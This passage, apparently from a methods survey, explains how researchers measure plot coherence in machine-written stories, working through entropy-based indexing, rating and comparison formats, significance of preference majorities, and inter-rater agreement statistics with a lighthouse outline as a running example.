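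The readers of the conventional story did infer motives, which may be why the differences were so small. They tended to accept an answer as good if nothing in the story counted against it. Riedl and Young suggest that readers keep several explanations of a character's behaviour in mind until the story rules them out. A rater who reads the lighthouse outline this way may decide that the harbour master secretly admires Mara, and then report that the plot makes sense.

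To find out whether an explanation comes from the plot or from the reader, a study could have raters write their own answer to the "why" question and quote the step that supports it. An answer with no supporting step would show that the rater had supplied the motive. Other raters could then check the answers, and some evidence suggests they would agree. In *TellMeWhy* (2021), a collection of "why" questions about short stories, raters judged 96% of human answers valid, with an agreement of 0.88, where 1 is perfect.

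### Fabula Entropy Indexing

A graph of goals takes work to build and has to be correct. *Fabula Entropy Indexing* (Castricato, Frazier and colleagues, 2021) proposes a measure that instead uses readers' answers to true-or-false questions about a story. It compares the answers with each other, so it needs no answer key. Readers of a coherent story should form similar pictures of its world and so give similar answers, while readers of an incoherent story have to guess, so their answers should differ.

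The measure of disagreement is entropy. If a share *p* of readers answer "true" to a question, its entropy is

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

The entropy of the answers to a question is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when readers split evenly. A story's score is the average over its questions, and a lower score means greater coherence. Suppose ten readers of the lighthouse outline answer two questions. Nine agree that the storm endangers the ship, which gives an entropy of 0.47. Five think the harbour master has forgiven Mara and five think he hasn't, which gives an entropy of 1. The outline's score is therefore about 0.73.

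Castricato and colleagues compute two versions of the score. *World coherence* uses questions about descriptions, such as whether a character who bumps his head on a door frame can be short. *Transitional coherence* uses questions about how events relate before and after a major turning point, and is closer to causal coherence. One question template covers whether an object in one line is necessary for the events in another.

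They tested each version on nine human-written stories or plot outlines and on damaged copies. To damage world coherence, four people outside the team swapped adjectives and adverbs for their opposites. To damage transitional coherence, the team took plots from *Plotto*, a catalogue of plot points with notes on which can follow which, and shuffled three of the five points in each, so that a burglar could, for example, get away with a crime before he is born.

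The 180 participants each read three texts, either all original or all damaged, and answered 10 to 15 questions about each. If the groups were equal in size, about 15 people read each version of each text. Average entropy was lower for the originals on both measures. Castricato and colleagues report no significance test because, they say, such tests are undefined for entropy. But each text has a single score, so the nine scores for the originals could be compared with the nine for the damaged versions, for instance by checking how often randomly regrouping the scores gives as large a difference.

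The transitional measure seemed weaker, since even the undamaged plots scored worse on it than the undamaged stories did on the other measure. Castricato and colleagues suggest that readers may tolerate reordered events, that *Plotto*'s plot points may connect only loosely, or that shuffling doesn't always make a plot incoherent.

A more basic difficulty is that readers can agree that a story makes no sense. In one template, readers judge whether the events in one line contradict those in another. If all ten readers answer that step 5 of the lighthouse outline contradicts step 1, the entropy is 0, the best possible score. In another template, they judge whether a line depends causally on the line before. For the plot about the clock, the cousin and the letter, everyone would answer "no" each time, and the entropy would again be 0. The measure works only if the questions make readers guess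 at something the story should have settled, as the question about forgiveness does. Castricato and colleagues recognise that the results depend heavily on the questions, but they also hold that it doesn't matter what the answers are.

Their test also didn't include the fault that matters most here, an effect left in place after its cause is deleted. They swapped adjectives, which creates contradictions, and shuffled plot points, which creates impossible sequences. A direct test would take a plot in which Mara saves the harbour master's son, remove the rescue, and ask both groups of readers why the harbour master gives her his boat.

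*Automated Story Generation as Question-Answering* (2021) applies the method to machine-written stories. Its system, EDGAR, works backwards from the ending, generating questions about how each event came about and adding the answers as earlier events. Readers answered seven true-or-false questions about each of the 33 stories in the evaluation. Entropy was 15.9% lower for EDGAR's stories than for those of a language model that also wrote backwards but didn't generate questions. That suggests EDGAR's questions helped, although entropy doesn't measure whether the reasons readers agreed on were sensible.

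### Rating logic and causal connection separately

*Retell, Reward, Repeat* (Liu, Muston and colleagues, 2026) had raters score contradictions and causal gaps separately. The stories were five sentences long, and a writer had to produce a new ending after one event had changed. In one story, Kimmy is on a trip to Paris and her plane has just landed. In the changed version, the plane crashes and everyone on board dies. A human writer continued with her parents planning the funeral.

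The team chose the 50 tasks in which the endings by three small language models differed most from each other. Each task also had a human ending, which made 200 stories in total. Three of the paper's authors rated the stories without knowing who or what had written each one. Two of the three had no part in training the models.

The raters first tagged the stages of the narrative, following the theorist Tzvetan Todorov. A complete narrative in his sense begins with a stable situation, which some event disrupts. A character or the narrator recognises the disruption, someone tries to resolve it, and a new stable situation follows. A story with no disruption scored 1 for "narrativity". Otherwise its score was the number of different stages plus one, up to 5.

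They then scored three criteria from 1 to 3. A *logical* story doesn't contradict itself. A *rational* one has no causal or contextual break between its events. A *complete* one keeps all the main stages of the original story. The instructions gave an example of an irrational story that contains no contradiction: "I was eating dinner. The waiter spilt wine. I finally got my car fixed."

The two faults can occur separately. Averaged over the three raters, the stories by Llama-3.1-8B scored 2.62 for logic but only 2.07 for rationality, while those by Qwen-3-8B scored 2.65 and 2.41. If the raters had assessed only contradictions, the study would have missed most of what was wrong with Llama's stories. Human-written endings scored highest on every criterion. These models are small, and the selection favoured tasks on which they disagreed, so the scores don't indicate what the best current models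 can do.

Counting a story's stages was a poor way to check whether its events made causal sense. After training to imitate human endings, Llama often repeated the original ending regardless of what had changed. The stories had all their stages, but some didn't fit the new events. For example, Kimmy dies in the crash and then enjoys the museums. After the training, a model judge's score for Llama's narrativity rose from 4.35 to 4.69 out of 5, while its score for logic fell from 2.74 to 2.32.

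The raters agreed moderately on rationality, with an average correlation of 0.46 between each rater's scores and the median of the other two. For logic the average was only 0.24, and one rater judged 27% of the stories illogical while another judged 4.5% illogical. In one story, Evan goes to buy a bicycle, finds he has forgotten his money and looks around for something else he can afford. One rater objected that Evan could afford nothing. Another assumed he had left behind only the large sum for the bicycle and still had his everyday cash.

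The instructions may have contributed to the disagreement. Their example of an illogical story is a woman who loses the job that meant everything to her and walks home smiling. Her reaction is unexplained, much like the harbour master's gift, but not contradictory, so raters who followed the definition could score the same story differently from those who followed the example. ConStory-Bench has a similar problem, since it counts "effects without causes" as inconsistencies.

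### When a missing cause is a fault

Nothing in the lighthouse outline causes the storm, and no reader would complain about that. Riedl and Young's planner also allows such events, because it requires a motive for deliberate actions but not for "happenings" such as accidents and forces of nature. Gu and colleagues' PLOTTER is stricter and requires a path from the beginning of the plot to every event and from every event to the ending. But the path can include foreshadowing as well as causes, so an early mention of a falling barometer would be enough to connect the storm to earlier events.

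Whether a coincidence is acceptable depends largely on how it affects the chain of causes. The storm creates a problem, and Mara's actions then matter to how it ends. If the wind dropped just before the ship reached the rocks, that would be no less likely than the storm, but it would save the ship whatever Mara had done, and the unlocking of the lamp room would lead to nothing. A rater can test a coincidence by removing the characters' earlier efforts and asking whether the outcome would change. If it wouldn't, the coincidence has made those efforts pointless. That can be the point of a story, but a premise about a keeper who must light her lamp leads readers to expect that her efforts will matter.

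A cause may also come later in the text than its effect. The harbour master might reveal in a final step that Mara pulled his son from the sea years ago. The rescue still comes before the gift in the network, because the links follow the order of events, not the order of telling. Van den Broek and colleagues note that ordinary stories sometimes put an effect before its cause for stylistic reasons. Briner, Virtue and Kurby suggest that people process causally related events more slowly when a text presents them out of order. Liu and colleagues prepared their raters for such stories with an example that opens on a runner crossing a finish line and then goes back to the injury that made him take up the challenge.

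Asking readers the same question at several points would help distinguish a delayed explanation from a missing one. Castricato and colleagues mention that researchers could track readers' understanding by questioning them before and after each major event. Suppose that, right after the gift, 10 of 20 readers believe that the harbour master owes Mara a debt, an entropy of 1. If 19 believe it after the final step, entropy has fallen to 0.29 and the explanation was only delayed. If the outline ends with the ship's rescue and readers are still evenly divided, the explanation is missing.

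The same approach works for surprises, with one more question. Before the gift, readers would predict what the harbour master will do, and at the end they would explain why he did it. If a surprise succeeds, few readers predict it but most give the same explanation afterwards. In a predictable plot, readers get both the prediction and the explanation right. With the current outline, readers would neither predict the gift nor agree on the reason for it.

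Entropy doesn't help with a mystery that the author means to leave open, because readers will disagree at the end about whether the gap is deliberate or an oversight. The characters' reactions are a better guide. If Mara asks the harbour master why he is helping her and he walks off without a word, her question at least marks his motive as unexplained. In the lighthouse outline, however, she takes the boat and nobody remarks on it.

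## Scales, comparisons and error marking

To compare story-writing systems, researchers have to turn raters' opinions about contradictions, vague steps and missing motives into numbers. Those numbers depend on the format of the rating task as well as on the plot.

A corrected version of the lighthouse outline, useful for comparison, changes only three steps. In step 3, a fisherman finds the key in his net and returns it to Mara. In step 4, she pulls the harbour master's son out of the water instead of pouring tea. In step 6, the harbour master gives her his boat in thanks. This version explains how Mara gets the key back and why she gets the boat, and its steps are about equally detailed.

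### Ratings on a scale

In the simplest format, raters read one text and give it a score. *LLM Review* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) used this format to check the scores of a model judge. Nine students read science fiction stories of about 300 words and scored each from 0 to 5 on five criteria: scientific concepts, speculative logic, depth of character, world-building and ethical themes. The team averaged the nine scores for each criterion.

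None of these criteria is specifically about contradictions or missing causes, although speculative logic comes close. For every criterion, a 0 means possible plagiarism and poor quality, and a 5 means highly creative writing of good quality. A student who finds a story original but illogical therefore has no obvious score to give it for logic. The model judge used the same scale, and its averages for the best system were between 3.96 and 4.04 on all five criteria. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that it was scoring general quality rather than each criterion separately.

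In OpenMEVA, Guan and colleagues asked for a single overall rating from 1 to 5, citing earlier evidence that scores for different aspects of a text are highly correlated even when researchers design the task carefully. But separate scores can be useful if each criterion has its own definition. When Liu and colleagues had raters score contradictions and causal gaps separately, one model's stories did much worse on causal gaps.

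### Deducting points for errors

An overall rating is vague, so Guan and colleagues told raters to start each story at five points and deduct points for specific errors: repetitive plots, unrelated events, conflicting logic and chaotic scenes.

The examples all continue the sentence "My dad likes watermelon very much." One loses a point for conflicting logic because the father eats a watermelon, goes out to buy another and then doesn't want to eat watermelons. Another loses two points because he dislikes the watermelon he is given and then asks the narrator to be his girlfriend. Raters' final ratings didn't have to match their deductions exactly, so the ratings still depended partly on impression.

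Each rater scored seven stories with the same opening. Five were by different programs, one by a human writer, and one the team had deliberately damaged, for instance by shuffling it. The team rejected all seven ratings if the human story got less than 4 or the damaged one more than 2. This rule removed 38.7% of the sets of ratings for five-sentence stories and 75.4% of those for longer ones.

The rule excludes careless raters, but also careful ones who find a real fault in the human story. This is more likely with the longer stories, because the team cut them to about 250 words and may have removed the explanation of an odd event. With three quarters of the sets excluded, the remaining ratings come disproportionately from people who shared the researchers' view of which stories were good.

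More recently, Rajendhran and colleagues had a language model deduct the points when they trained POLARIS.

### Yes-or-no tests

Chakrabarty and colleagues condensed 126 measures proposed by eight writers and teachers into their fourteen yes-or-no tests. They chose this format because earlier research had found that adding points to a scale doesn't make answers more reliable or valid. A story's score is the number of tests it passes. The *New Yorker* stories passed an average of 11.9, compared with about 4 for Claude 1.3 and GPT-4 and about 1 for GPT-3.5.

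Besides the questions on pacing and on scene and summary, four are especially relevant to plot. These are the percentages of "yes" answers:

| Question | *New Yorker* | Claude 1.3 | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do the elements form a unified, engaging and satisfying whole? | 91.7 | 55.6 | 33.3 | 22.2 |
| Does the ending feel natural and earned? | 91.7 | 33.3 | 19.4 | 8.3 |
| Are there turns that are both surprising and appropriate? | 88.9 | 30.6 | 19.4 | 11.1 |
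| Are all the characters suitably developed, with none there only to serve the plot? | 61.1 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 8.3 |

The original harbour master would probably fail the last test, since he appears only to supply a boat. But no test specifically covers contradictions, and several combine different qualities. For example, a "no" to the first question could mean that the story is disjointed or just dull.

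The raters' written reasons help to distinguish these problems, which all receive the same "no" on that question. Experts who failed stories on it mentioned contradictory details, illogical events, undeveloped plot points, rambling prose and a lack of focus.

Adding up the tests also gives them equal weight, so an original form counts as much as a coherent plot. When the experts ranked the four stories written to each plot, they put Claude's second almost twice as often as GPT-4's, although the two models passed nearly the same share of tests (30.0% and 27.9%). The experts may have cared more about some tests than others, or about qualities that the tests leave out.

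### Choosing between two texts

In the Re3 study, Yang and colleagues showed raters a premise and two complete stories and asked, "Which story has a more coherent overarching plot?" The possible answers were "Story A", "Story B", "Both are about equally good" and "Neither is good". In two more questions with the same answers, raters judged which story was more interesting and which was closer to the premise. For each story, they then ticked any problems on a list, such as "Factual inconsistencies/oddities", and guessed whether a human had written it.

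The answer options combine a comparison with a judgment of quality. A rater who finds both plots bad, but story A's slightly better, could reasonably choose either "Story A" or "Neither is good". For DOC, Yang and colleagues changed the question to "Which passage has a more coherent overall plot?" and the last answer to "Neither is very coherent; hard to say which is better". They reworded the "both" answer in the same way. The new wording makes it clearer that raters with a preference should state it.

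The scores also need careful reading, because a "both" answer counts in favour of both systems. Let *a* and *c* be the percentages of raters who choose only the first or only the second system, *b* the percentage who answer "both" and *n* the percentage who answer "neither". The two published scores are *a* + *b* and *c* + *b*, and since all four percentages add up to 100,

(*a* + *b*) + (*c* + *b*) = 100 + *b* − *n*

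On plot coherence, Re3 scored 60.0 and a simpler program that continued each story from its most recent text scored 45.7. The scores add up to 105.7 because raters could also answer "both" or "neither", and "both" was 5.7 points more common. The scores don't show how many raters had a preference. If nobody answered "neither", 54.3% chose Re3 and 40.0% chose the other program, which gives Re3 58% of the raters with a preference. If 30% answered "neither", the figures are 24.3% and 10.0%, which gives Re3 71%.

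Sometimes the scores alone show that a question barely separates two systems. *Collective Critics for Creative Story Generation* (Bae and Kim, 2024) used the same format to compare 300 pairs of story plans, one by DOC and one by its own system, in which several models criticise and revise a plan. The systems scored 95.1 and 96.0 on faithfulness to the premise. The formula implies that at least 91% of the answers were "both", so fewer than one in ten expressed a preference.

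All these scores are relative to the other system in the comparison. DOC scored 67.6 for coherence against Re3 and 80.8 against a simpler program, because the simpler program was weaker than Re3. A system that scores 80 in one paper therefore isn't necessarily better than one that scores 70 in another.

Even questions about a single story can give different results from one comparison to the next. The share of Re3's stories that raters thought were written by humans ranged from 67.3% to 87.3% across comparisons. Each comparison used different raters and showed Re3's stories beside those of a different program, so either difference could explain the variation.

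### How large a majority has to be

Suppose that 100 people each compare a different pair of outlines and 65 prefer system A. If the systems were equally good, the expected share would be 50%, with a standard error of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05

or five percentage points. The result is 15 points from an even split, which is three standard errors. Chance alone would produce a majority this large, for either system, only about once in 280 such studies. A result of 55 is one standard error from an even split and could easily be luck. A 55% majority would need 900 independent choices to be three standard errors away.

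Ratings of the same pair of outlines are not independent, because the raters are all reacting to the same two texts. If system A happened to produce an unusually good outline for one premise, most raters will prefer it. When 100 people compare only one pair and 65 choose A's outline, their ratings are good evidence about those two outlines but almost none about how the systems compare on other premises.

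If *m* people rate each pair and *ρ* is the correlation between two ratings of the same pair, *N* ratings are worth about

*N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. Take 100 ratings that come from 20 pairs with five raters each, and let *ρ* be 0.5. They are worth about 33 independent ratings, which raises the standard error to 8.7 points. The same 65% majority is then only 1.7 standard errors from an even split. Adding pairs therefore helps more than adding raters to the same pairs.

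Ratings can also be related because one person brings the same tastes to every pair they judge, or because passages from the same story share its characters and earlier mistakes. In the main DOC comparison, the passages came from only 20 stories, with three raters per pair of passages. Yang and colleagues used 10 stories when they removed parts of DOC to test their importance. In that test, DOC scored 73.5 for coherence and a version without the detailed outline scored 61.8, but the difference was not statistically significant.

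The statistical significance of a lead also depends on how many raters were undecided. Re3's lead of 14.3 points came from 300 ratings, three for each of 100 premises. Assuming the ratings were all independent, the lead would be 2.6 standard errors if nobody answered "neither" and 4.2 if 30% did. Papers should therefore publish the percentage for each of the four answers.

### What raters mean by "coherent"

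A question about coherence can cover at least three faults, namely contradiction, a missing cause and topic drift, in which the story moves away from its subject. The corrected lighthouse outline can be changed to introduce each one. Removing the fisherman creates a contradiction, because Mara then uses a key that is still in the sea. Removing the rescue of the son leaves the harbour master with no reason to help her. Having Mara leave in step 5 to open a bakery in the city introduces topic drift. Raters might prefer the corrected outline to each of these versions by the same margin, even though each needs a different repair.

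The Re3 results suggest that raters were responding mostly to drift. Yang and colleagues describe the simpler program's stories as rambling series of passages, often unrelated to the premise or to each other. Re3 led by 14 points on coherence and 20 on closeness to the premise. But raters ticked "Factual inconsistencies/oddities" for 27% of Re3's stories and 28% of the simpler program's, so Re3's lead on coherence did not come from raters noticing fewer contradictions.

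They may have missed many, though. Their instructions were to "quickly read or skim" both stories, with an estimated five minutes for the whole task. Finishing two stories of 2,000 to 2,500 words each in that time would mean reading at least 800 words a minute. At that speed, a reader can notice that a story has changed subject but will often miss a contradiction between two details.

One story can also drift less from its outline than another but contradict itself more. In a separate DOC experiment, people helped plan stories with both systems. One participant wrote that DOC's story stayed closer to the outline, but Re3's contradicted itself a little less and was perhaps the better story. If asked which was more coherent, this person would have had to decide which fault mattered more, and the answer wouldn't have recorded the reason.

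Researchers also use "coherence" differently within a single study. Bae and Kim defined the coherence of a story plan as how logically organised and interconnected it was. For finished stories, they asked about the relevance of individual sentences and their causal and temporal links. Their system led DOC by 10.6 points for plans and 2.8 for stories. Because the questions differed, the smaller lead for stories does not show that most of the improvement was lost in the writing.

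Separate questions would be more informative. Raters could say whether any event conflicts with another, whether any important outcome lacks a cause, and whether the plot abandons its premise. They should also identify the relevant steps, since otherwise a rater who dislikes an outline may answer all three unfavourably.

### Naming the faults

For *UNION*, an automatic metric from 2020, seven annotators assigned types of error to 381 faulty machine-written stories. A story could have several types:

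| Type of error | Share of stories |
|---|---|
| Conflicting logic: wrong causes or wrong order in time | 67.5% |
| Poor coherence: unrelated words or events in an otherwise reasonable plot | 56.2% |
| Chaotic scenes: hard to understand, or several of the other errors | 50.4% |
| Repeated plots | 44.1% |
| Others | 12.9% |

About three quarters of the stories had at least two of the four main types, so a single label would have lost a lot of information. The categories still combine faults that plot evaluators might want to separate. For example, Mara's impossible use of the key and the harbour master's unexplained gift would probably both count as conflicting logic. Vague and over-detailed steps have no category, and "chaotic scenes" overlaps with the others by definition.

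The most common type of error also depends on the study. OpenMEVA used almost the same four types as UNION, and both studies had raters judge five-sentence stories by programs trained on the same collection. In OpenMEVA, at least three of five raters agreed on exactly one type of error for 467 stories. Of these, 319 had unrelated events and 39 had conflicting logic. Under a similar rule in UNION, which required agreement from three of seven raters, 38 stories had poor coherence and 61 had conflicting logic.

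Part of the reason may be that OpenMEVA's category was broader, since it included events unrelated to the story's opening sentence. The programs also differed somewhat. Neither study can establish which error is most common in machine-written stories generally, and the programs are now long out of date.

Labels for a whole story don't record where its faults are or how many it has, unlike the quoted passages in ConStory-Bench or the marked steps in the CONCOCT study.

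### The lighthouse outline in three formats

Suppose that raters evaluate both lighthouse outlines by deducting points, by choosing the more coherent one and by marking faulty steps. The results might look like this, with invented figures:

| Format | Original outline | Corrected outline | Information lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points deducted from 5 | 3, with one point off for the key and one for the tea | 5 | Which faults cost points, unless raters list them |
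| Choice between the two | 8 of 100 raters choose it | 92 of 100 raters choose it | How many faults there are, and whether the winner is good |
| Error marking | Step 3 too vague, step 4 too detailed, step 5 contradicts step 1, step 6 lacks a motive | No marks | How much each fault matters to readers |

Suppose the author repairs only the contradiction in the original outline. The outline's rating rises to 4, and the marks for step 5 disappear. But most raters will still prefer the fully corrected outline, so the comparison may hardly change. The marks are the most useful result for an author who wants to know what to fix next.

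Error marking depends on raters finding each fault, and the English majors who read the FlawedFictions stories missed more than a third of the flawed ones. Marks on existing steps also can't record a missing step, such as the lighting of the lamp, and a simple count gives the half cup of tea the same weight as the impossible key. Comparisons account for severity better because raters weigh the faults themselves, but the result doesn't show how they weighed them.

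The formats therefore work best together. A researcher could use comparisons of complete outlines to find out which system readers prefer, and error marks to find out why. Collecting the preferences first, or from different people, would be best because a rater who has just marked an outline's errors may judge it more harshly than an ordinary reader would.

### Excerpts and whole stories

For Re3, Yang and colleagues had raters read complete stories. For DOC, they switched to passages of 1,000 to 1,500 words to reduce noise, and paired passages that covered the same main event in the outline. This allows a fairer comparison of how well each system wrote that part of the story, but makes the question about the "overall plot" harder to interpret because raters see only part of it. Raters probably had to rush even the shorter task, since it paid $1.20, which at the intended $20 an hour allows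 less than four minutes for two passages.

*UNION* cut its longer stories to about 200 words, although the human-written stories in that collection average 734.5. It did so partly because the programs of the time couldn't sustain a longer plot and partly because raters had trouble agreeing about long stories. The ratings therefore covered mostly openings, where an abandoned storyline can look like one the author has yet to develop.

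Showing raters only an excerpt can hide a fault in a plot or make a sound plot look faulty. If raters see only steps 4 to 7 of the original lighthouse outline, they miss the contradiction because they don't know that Mara threw away the key. If they see only steps 5 to 7 of the corrected version, the harbour master's gift of his boat seems to lack a cause because they haven't seen what he is thanking her for.

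Outlines have an advantage here because raters can read a whole plot in a few minutes. Bae and Kim say a detailed story plan is typically around 1,000 tokens, or several hundred words, so a careful reader could compare two in less time than it takes to read one of Re3's stories. When a finished story is too long to read in full, a summary of the earlier events would help raters judge an excerpt, provided it includes the facts the excerpt depends on.

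## Agreement between raters and how it is measured

Measures of agreement show how much a result depends on who did the rating. If one rater gives the lighthouse outline 2 out of 5 for coherence and another gives it 4, a researcher who hired only one of them would publish a 2 or a 4 depending on which one it was.

*Raw agreement* is the share of items that two raters label the same way. It is easy to understand, but it can be high even when the raters disagree about almost every fault.

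### Rare faults and Cohen's kappa

Suppose two raters, A and B, read an outline of 100 steps. Each marks 6 steps as faulty, but they have only 2 of those steps in common.

| | B marks it | B leaves it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A marks it | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| A leaves it | 4 | 90 | 94 |
| Total | 6 | 94 | 100 |

The raters agree on 92 steps, so raw agreement is 92%. But 90 of those are steps that neither rater marked, and two people who each picked 6 steps at random would do nearly as well. The chance that both mark a given step would be 0.06 × 0.06, and the chance that both leave it would be 0.94 × 0.94. The agreement to expect by chance is therefore

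*P*ₑ = 0.06² + 0.94² = 0.887

Cohen's kappa compares this with the observed agreement, *P*ₒ:

κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ) = (0.920 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887) ≈ 0.29

Kappa is 1 when raters agree perfectly, 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that.

With so few marks, one more or one fewer in common changes kappa a great deal. If the raters had 3 marks in common instead of 2, kappa would be 0.47, and if they had only 1, it would be 0.11. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures, recommends publishing a confidence interval with every coefficient. That interval will often be wide for rare faults.

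James also describes a measure that leaves out the steps neither rater marked. The researcher treats one rater's marks as the answer key and calculates the other's precision, recall and F1. A and B each marked 6 steps and had 2 in common, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.33. The measure is useful alongside kappa because it shows directly that each rater confirmed only a third of the other's marks.

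Items that neither rater marks can push raw agreement close to 100%. Menzner and Leidner (2026), in *Multi-Label Agreement*, give the example of the drawing that looks like either a rabbit or a duck. People may disagree about which one they see, but they all agree that it shows no other animal, so asking about more animals raises raw agreement. Likewise, if the outline had 900 more steps and neither rater marked any of them, raw agreement would rise to 99.2%, but kappa only to 0.33.

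Shared omissions can sometimes be evidence of agreement. Menzner and Leidner mention engineers who inspect an aircraft and leave the box for a defect unticked, which confirms that they looked and found nothing. An unmarked step in a plot outline is harder to interpret, because the rater may have checked it against the rest of the plot or just read past it.

Marks are rare in plot studies, including the CONCOCT test of pacing. If two people each marked 5% of steps at random, they would agree on 90.5% of all steps.

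### Three or more raters

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to any fixed number of raters. For each item, it uses the share of *pairs* of raters who agree. If *n* people rate item *i* and *n*ᵢⱼ of them choose category *j*, that share is

*P*ᵢ = Σⱼ *n*ᵢⱼ(*n*ᵢⱼ − 1) / (*n*(*n* − 1))

Suppose three raters look for faults in the original lighthouse outline. All three mark steps 3 and 5, two mark step 4, one marks step 6, and nobody marks the other three. The raters are unanimous on five steps, so *P*ᵢ is 1 for each of those. On steps 4 and 6, only one of the three pairs of raters agrees, so *P*ᵢ is 1/3. The average across all seven steps is 0.81. The raters make 9 marks out of a possible 21, or 43%, so chance agreement is 0.43² + 0.57² = 0.51, and kappa is (0.81 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51) = 0.61.

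Fleiss' kappa also suits questions with several unordered answers, such as the four-way choice in the Re3 study, where agreement was low.

When people compare two systems, kappa depends on how the researcher records their answers. Suppose two people each compare 100 pairs of outlines and each prefer system A's in 92 of them, but the pairs where one prefers the other system are unrelated to the pairs where the other person does. They agree on 0.92² + 0.08² = 85% of the pairs. If the researcher records which system each person chose, the agreement expected by chance is also 85%, and kappa is 0. If the researcher records whether each person chose the outline on the left or the right, and each system appeared equally often on each side, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.71.

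Both figures are correct. Kappa measures whether the two raters agree about which outline is better when their choices are recorded by position, but only whether they agree about the exceptions when their choices are recorded by system. Papers should state which method they used, because the two figures can differ more when one system is much better than the other.

### Scores on a scale

On a five-point scale, 4 and 5 are close while 1 and 5 are far apart, but ordinary kappa counts both pairs simply as disagreements. Krippendorff's alpha lets the researcher choose how much each difference matters:

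α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

Here *D*ₒ is the average disagreement between scores of the same item, and *D*ₑ is the average disagreement between any two scores in the data, regardless of item. Any difference between yes-or-no marks counts as 1, while differences between numerical scores are usually squared. Alpha also works when some ratings are missing, as often happens when raters drop out. With no missing ratings and unordered labels, alpha is almost the same as Fleiss' kappa. In the lighthouse example above, alpha would be 0.63 and kappa is 0.61.

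Suppose a strict rater gives four outlines scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a lenient one gives the same outlines 2, 3, 4 and 5. They rank the outlines in the same order but never give the same outline the same score. The two scores for each outline differ by 1, so their average squared difference is 1. The average across all pairs of the eight scores is 3.43, so alpha is 1 − 1/3.43 = 0.71.

The *intraclass correlation*, or ICC, expresses agreement as a share of variance. Scores vary because the outlines differ in quality, because some raters are stricter than others, and because of everything else, such as a rater's mood or a misread sentence. If these three variances are *V*(outlines), *V*(raters) and *V*(rest), the reliability of a single rater's score is

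ICC(2,1) = *V*(outlines) / (*V*(outlines) + *V*(raters) + *V*(rest))

and the reliability of the average of *k* raters' scores is

ICC(2,*k*) = *V*(outlines) / (*V*(outlines) + (*V*(raters) + *V*(rest)) / *k*)

In the example, the variance between outlines is 1.67, the variance between raters is 0.5, and the residual variance is zero. The reliability is 1.67/2.17 = 0.77 for one rater and 1.67/1.92 = 0.87 for the average of both raters.

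The same eight scores therefore produce very different figures:

| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0 |
| Alpha, counting every difference equally | −0.12 |
| Alpha, using squared differences | 0.71 |
| ICC for one rater | 0.77 |
| ICC for the average of two raters | 0.87 |
| Correlation between the raters | 1 |

Whether correlation or absolute agreement is more relevant depends on the study design. Suppose two raters' scores correlate perfectly, but one rater always scores a point lower. If both rate outlines from every system, the stricter rater lowers every system's average equally, so correlation is the relevant measure. If the stricter rater scores only system A and the more lenient one scores only system B, system B gains a one-point advantage from the choice of rater alone. Correlation would not reveal this problem, but the difference between the raters would lower alpha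 and ICC(2,1).

### HANNA

The best-known agreement figures for machine-written stories come from *Of Human Criteria and Automatic Metrics* (Chhun, Colombo and colleagues, 2022). The paper introduced HANNA, a collection of 1,056 stories with human ratings, for testing automatic metrics. For each of 96 prompts, it contains one human-written story and ten by different programs.

Three workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, scored each story from 1 to 5 on six criteria. For comparison, they also saw the human-written story for the same prompt. The team paid them $0.28 a story for an estimated 90 to 120 seconds of work. To check that the workers had read the story, the team asked them to name the first character mentioned and rejected ratings that took less than 30 seconds.

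These are the reliabilities of the three-person averages, ICC(2,*k*) with *k* = 3:

| Criterion | Reliability | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | 0.56 | 0.48–0.63 |
| Relevance to the prompt | 0.48 | 0.18–0.65 |
| Engagement | 0.46 | 0.34–0.55 |
| Empathy | 0.34 | 0.25–0.41 |
| Coherence | 0.29 | 0.10–0.48 |
| Surprise | 0.28 | 0.16–0.37 |

The average reliability is 0.40. Coherence, which the team defined as how much the story makes sense, has the second-lowest reliability. It is the criterion most closely related to contradictions and missing causes.

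One prompt imagines an afterlife in which an exterminator must fight every creature he has killed. The human-written story received coherence scores of 5, 2 and 4. A machine-written story, in which hell is first a kind of prison and then a young man lying on his floor, received the same three scores. The two stories would therefore have the same average coherence score.

Chhun and colleagues describe their figures as between "fair" and "moderate". These labels come from Landis and Koch's 1977 scale for kappa, on which 0.21 to 0.40 is fair and 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate. James notes that researchers often expect an ICC above 0.75 before they call reliability strong, and none of HANNA's criteria comes close.

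Scores that are unreliable for a single story can still be useful for comparing systems, since each system's average covers 96 stories. Human-written stories averaged 4.43 ± 0.10 for coherence, while the best program averaged 3.31 ± 0.15. Noise in individual ratings can't explain a gap that large, but it could explain the differences between the programs, several of which scored between 3.1 and 3.3.

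*Do Language Models Enjoy Their Own Stories?* (Chhun, Suchanek and Clavel, 2024) used the same ratings to compare individual raters' rankings of the systems with the ranking from the three-person averages. The correlation averaged 0.73. This figure is somewhat inflated because each average includes the individual's own score, but it is still much higher than would be expected from the agreement on single stories.

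### How many raters are enough

Averaging more ratings makes the result more reliable, because random errors partly cancel out. Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, therefore argue that when a study uses averaged ratings, it should report the reliability of the average and not that of a single rater. The Spearman-Brown formula converts one into the other. If a single rater's reliability is *R*₁, the reliability of the average of *k* raters is

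*R*ₖ = *kR*₁ / (1 + (*k* − 1)*R*₁)

Solving for *R*₁ shows how reliable a single HANNA rater was on coherence:

*R*₁ = 0.29 / (3 − 2 × 0.29) ≈ 0.12

So only about 12% of the variance in one person's coherence scores reflects differences between the stories. To find out how many raters would raise the reliability to 0.8, solve the formula for *k*:

*k* = 0.8 × (1 − 0.12) / (0.12 × (1 − 0.8)) ≈ 29.4

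That means about 30 raters per story, ten times as many as HANNA had. The estimate is rough because the original figure has a wide 95% interval. The lower end, 0.10, would require 108 raters, and the upper end, 0.48, would require 13.

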